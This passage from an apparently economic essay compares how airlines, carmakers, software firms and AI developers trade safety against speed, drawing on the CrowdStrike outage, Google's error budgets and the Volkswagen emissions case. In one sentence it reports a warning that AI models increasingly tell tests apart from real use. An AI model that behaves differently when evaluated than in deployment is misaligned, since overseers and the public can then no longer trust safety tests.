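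This gives software companies a reason to fix holes quickly, but not necessarily to avoid creating them. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) model a company that can delay a product to remove its bugs or release it now and patch it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million. If a three-month delay would cost $5 million in lost sales and a patch costs $1 million, the company releases early. With ten times as many customers, the delay would cost $50 million and the patch still $1 million. A larger market therefore makes the company release a buggier product sooner and put more effort into patching it.

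In the model, early release benefits customers because they get the product sooner, and a monopolist may even wait longer than would be best for society. But better patching has the same effect as other safety gains in the theory of risk compensation, because a company that can repair mistakes cheaply can release a product with more of them. Releasing a product with more mistakes is much less attractive if the first one does damage that no patch can undo.

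On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. Parametrix, a company that insures against outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of it. Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability at a few million dollars, and Delta sued.

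Few customers left CrowdStrike. The company told investors that November that its gross retention rate, the share of subscription revenue it keeps from existing customers before counting extra purchases, had fallen by less than half a percentage point and was still above 97%. Some of that retention came from the free products and extended subscriptions CrowdStrike had offered customers. Annual recurring revenue kept growing, but yearly growth slowed from 32% at the end of July to 23% six months later.

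Customers may have stayed because switching was difficult. Replacing security software on every computer in a large company takes months, and many customers had signed contracts for several years. Staying could also have been sensible, since switching would have cost money, and after the failure CrowdStrike released its updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. In either case, few customers left over a very visible failure that had cost them billions.

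### The error budget

Google has made offsetting a management rule. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones, Petoff and Murphy, 2016), a book by the company's engineers, explains that users cannot tell a nearly perfect service from a perfect one, because their own phones and internet connections fail more often than the service does. Google therefore sets each service a reliability target below 100%. The gap between the target and 100% is the error budget, which the team running the service may use up.

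A service with a 99.9% uptime target can be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. If the team has used only ten of those minutes by the middle of the month, it can keep releasing new features, each of which might break something. If it has used all 43, it stops releasing them until the service has room for more downtime.

When each release causes ten minutes of downtime, a team can make four releases a month. If better automatic testing halves the downtime from each release, four would cause only 20 minutes. The team can now make eight, which brings the total back to 40 minutes and gives an offset share of 100%. If it has only six releases ready, downtime is 30 minutes and the offset share is 50%. Either way, the customer gets the promised reliability and receives new features sooner.

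The book also shows why a company would refuse to make a service more reliable. If a service earns $1 million, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900 in extra revenue, so spending $10,000 on it makes no sense. The calculation counts only Google's losses, which is reasonable for a video that won't load. It would badly undervalue the improvement if an outage could hurt someone who wasn't paying Google.

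Google sometimes spends its error budget on purpose. Its engineers found that other teams had begun to rely on an internal service called Chubby as if it never failed, which made its rare outages far more damaging. When Chubby did better than its target for a whole quarter, the engineers deliberately took it down for a while. Giving up some reliability reduced a larger risk because it forced other teams to prepare for failure. Users of a highly reliable AI system may need similar reminders to check its work.

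### Where AI fits

| | Airlines | Cars | Software | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers see failures? | Crashes, yes; differences between airlines, hardly | Poorly before crash tests, better since | Outages immediately; security holes often never | Everyday errors quickly; tail risk hardly at all |
| Who bears the loss? | Passengers, crew, insurers and the airline | Occupants, insurers and other road users | Mostly customers, because contracts limit liability | Customers, users and strangers |
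| Can customers switch? | Easily, where several airlines fly the route | At the next purchase, often years later | Slowly and at some cost | Often only after weeks of extra work |
| Do they want more performance? | Little more speed, but cheaper fares | Still more power and weight | Still more features | Less for simple tasks, much more for hard ones |

An AI model's everyday errors are about as visible as software outages, and a developer could manage them with an error budget. Its tail risk is harder to see, like the difference in safety between two airlines, and there is less evidence about it. Public investigators examine serious plane crashes and publish the causes, and airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades. AI has no comparable system of investigation, and developers replace their models too quickly for a long record to build up.

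Crash tests are the most hopeful precedent, since they let buyers reward safety they could not judge for themselves. But the institute can crash a real car under realistic conditions, while nobody can safely stage an AI catastrophe to see how a model behaves. Cars also usually behave the same in tests as on the road. An exception was Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company admitted in 2015 had software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests ran. The extra pollution harmed other people, so buyers had no reason to notice. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

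AI is a harder case than aviation because the losses fall on different people. Pilots are aboard the planes they fly, and an airline loses an aircraft in a crash, but an AI developer's staff and customers may be nowhere near the harm. In that respect, tail risk from AI is more like the extra weight of a large car, which benefits the owner and endangers other people.

The ease of switching seems to matter less than one might expect. Airline passengers can change carrier on their next trip, yet they soon returned to the DC-10. CrowdStrike's customers mostly stayed, although they had lost billions. AI customers are somewhere between the two in how easily they can switch. Even if changing models became easy, they would leave over a rare failure only if they remembered it, blamed the right company and believed that a rival was safer.

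The biggest difference between AI and aviation may be demand for performance. AI developers can still sell extra capability to customers with hard problems, so their position is closer to Ford's in 1956. For simple tasks such as translation, however, it may become more like that of airlines.

Releasing software first and fixing it later suits failures that are small, frequent and reversible. An AI developer can patch a filter or withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or undo what an agent has already done. Error budgets also suit small, frequent failures. A Google team that has used 20 minutes of its allowed downtime can see that it has 23 left and slow down. But if an AI developer allowed itself one disaster in every ten million tasks, its records would show an unused budget until the first disaster, even if the true rate were a hundred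 times the limit.
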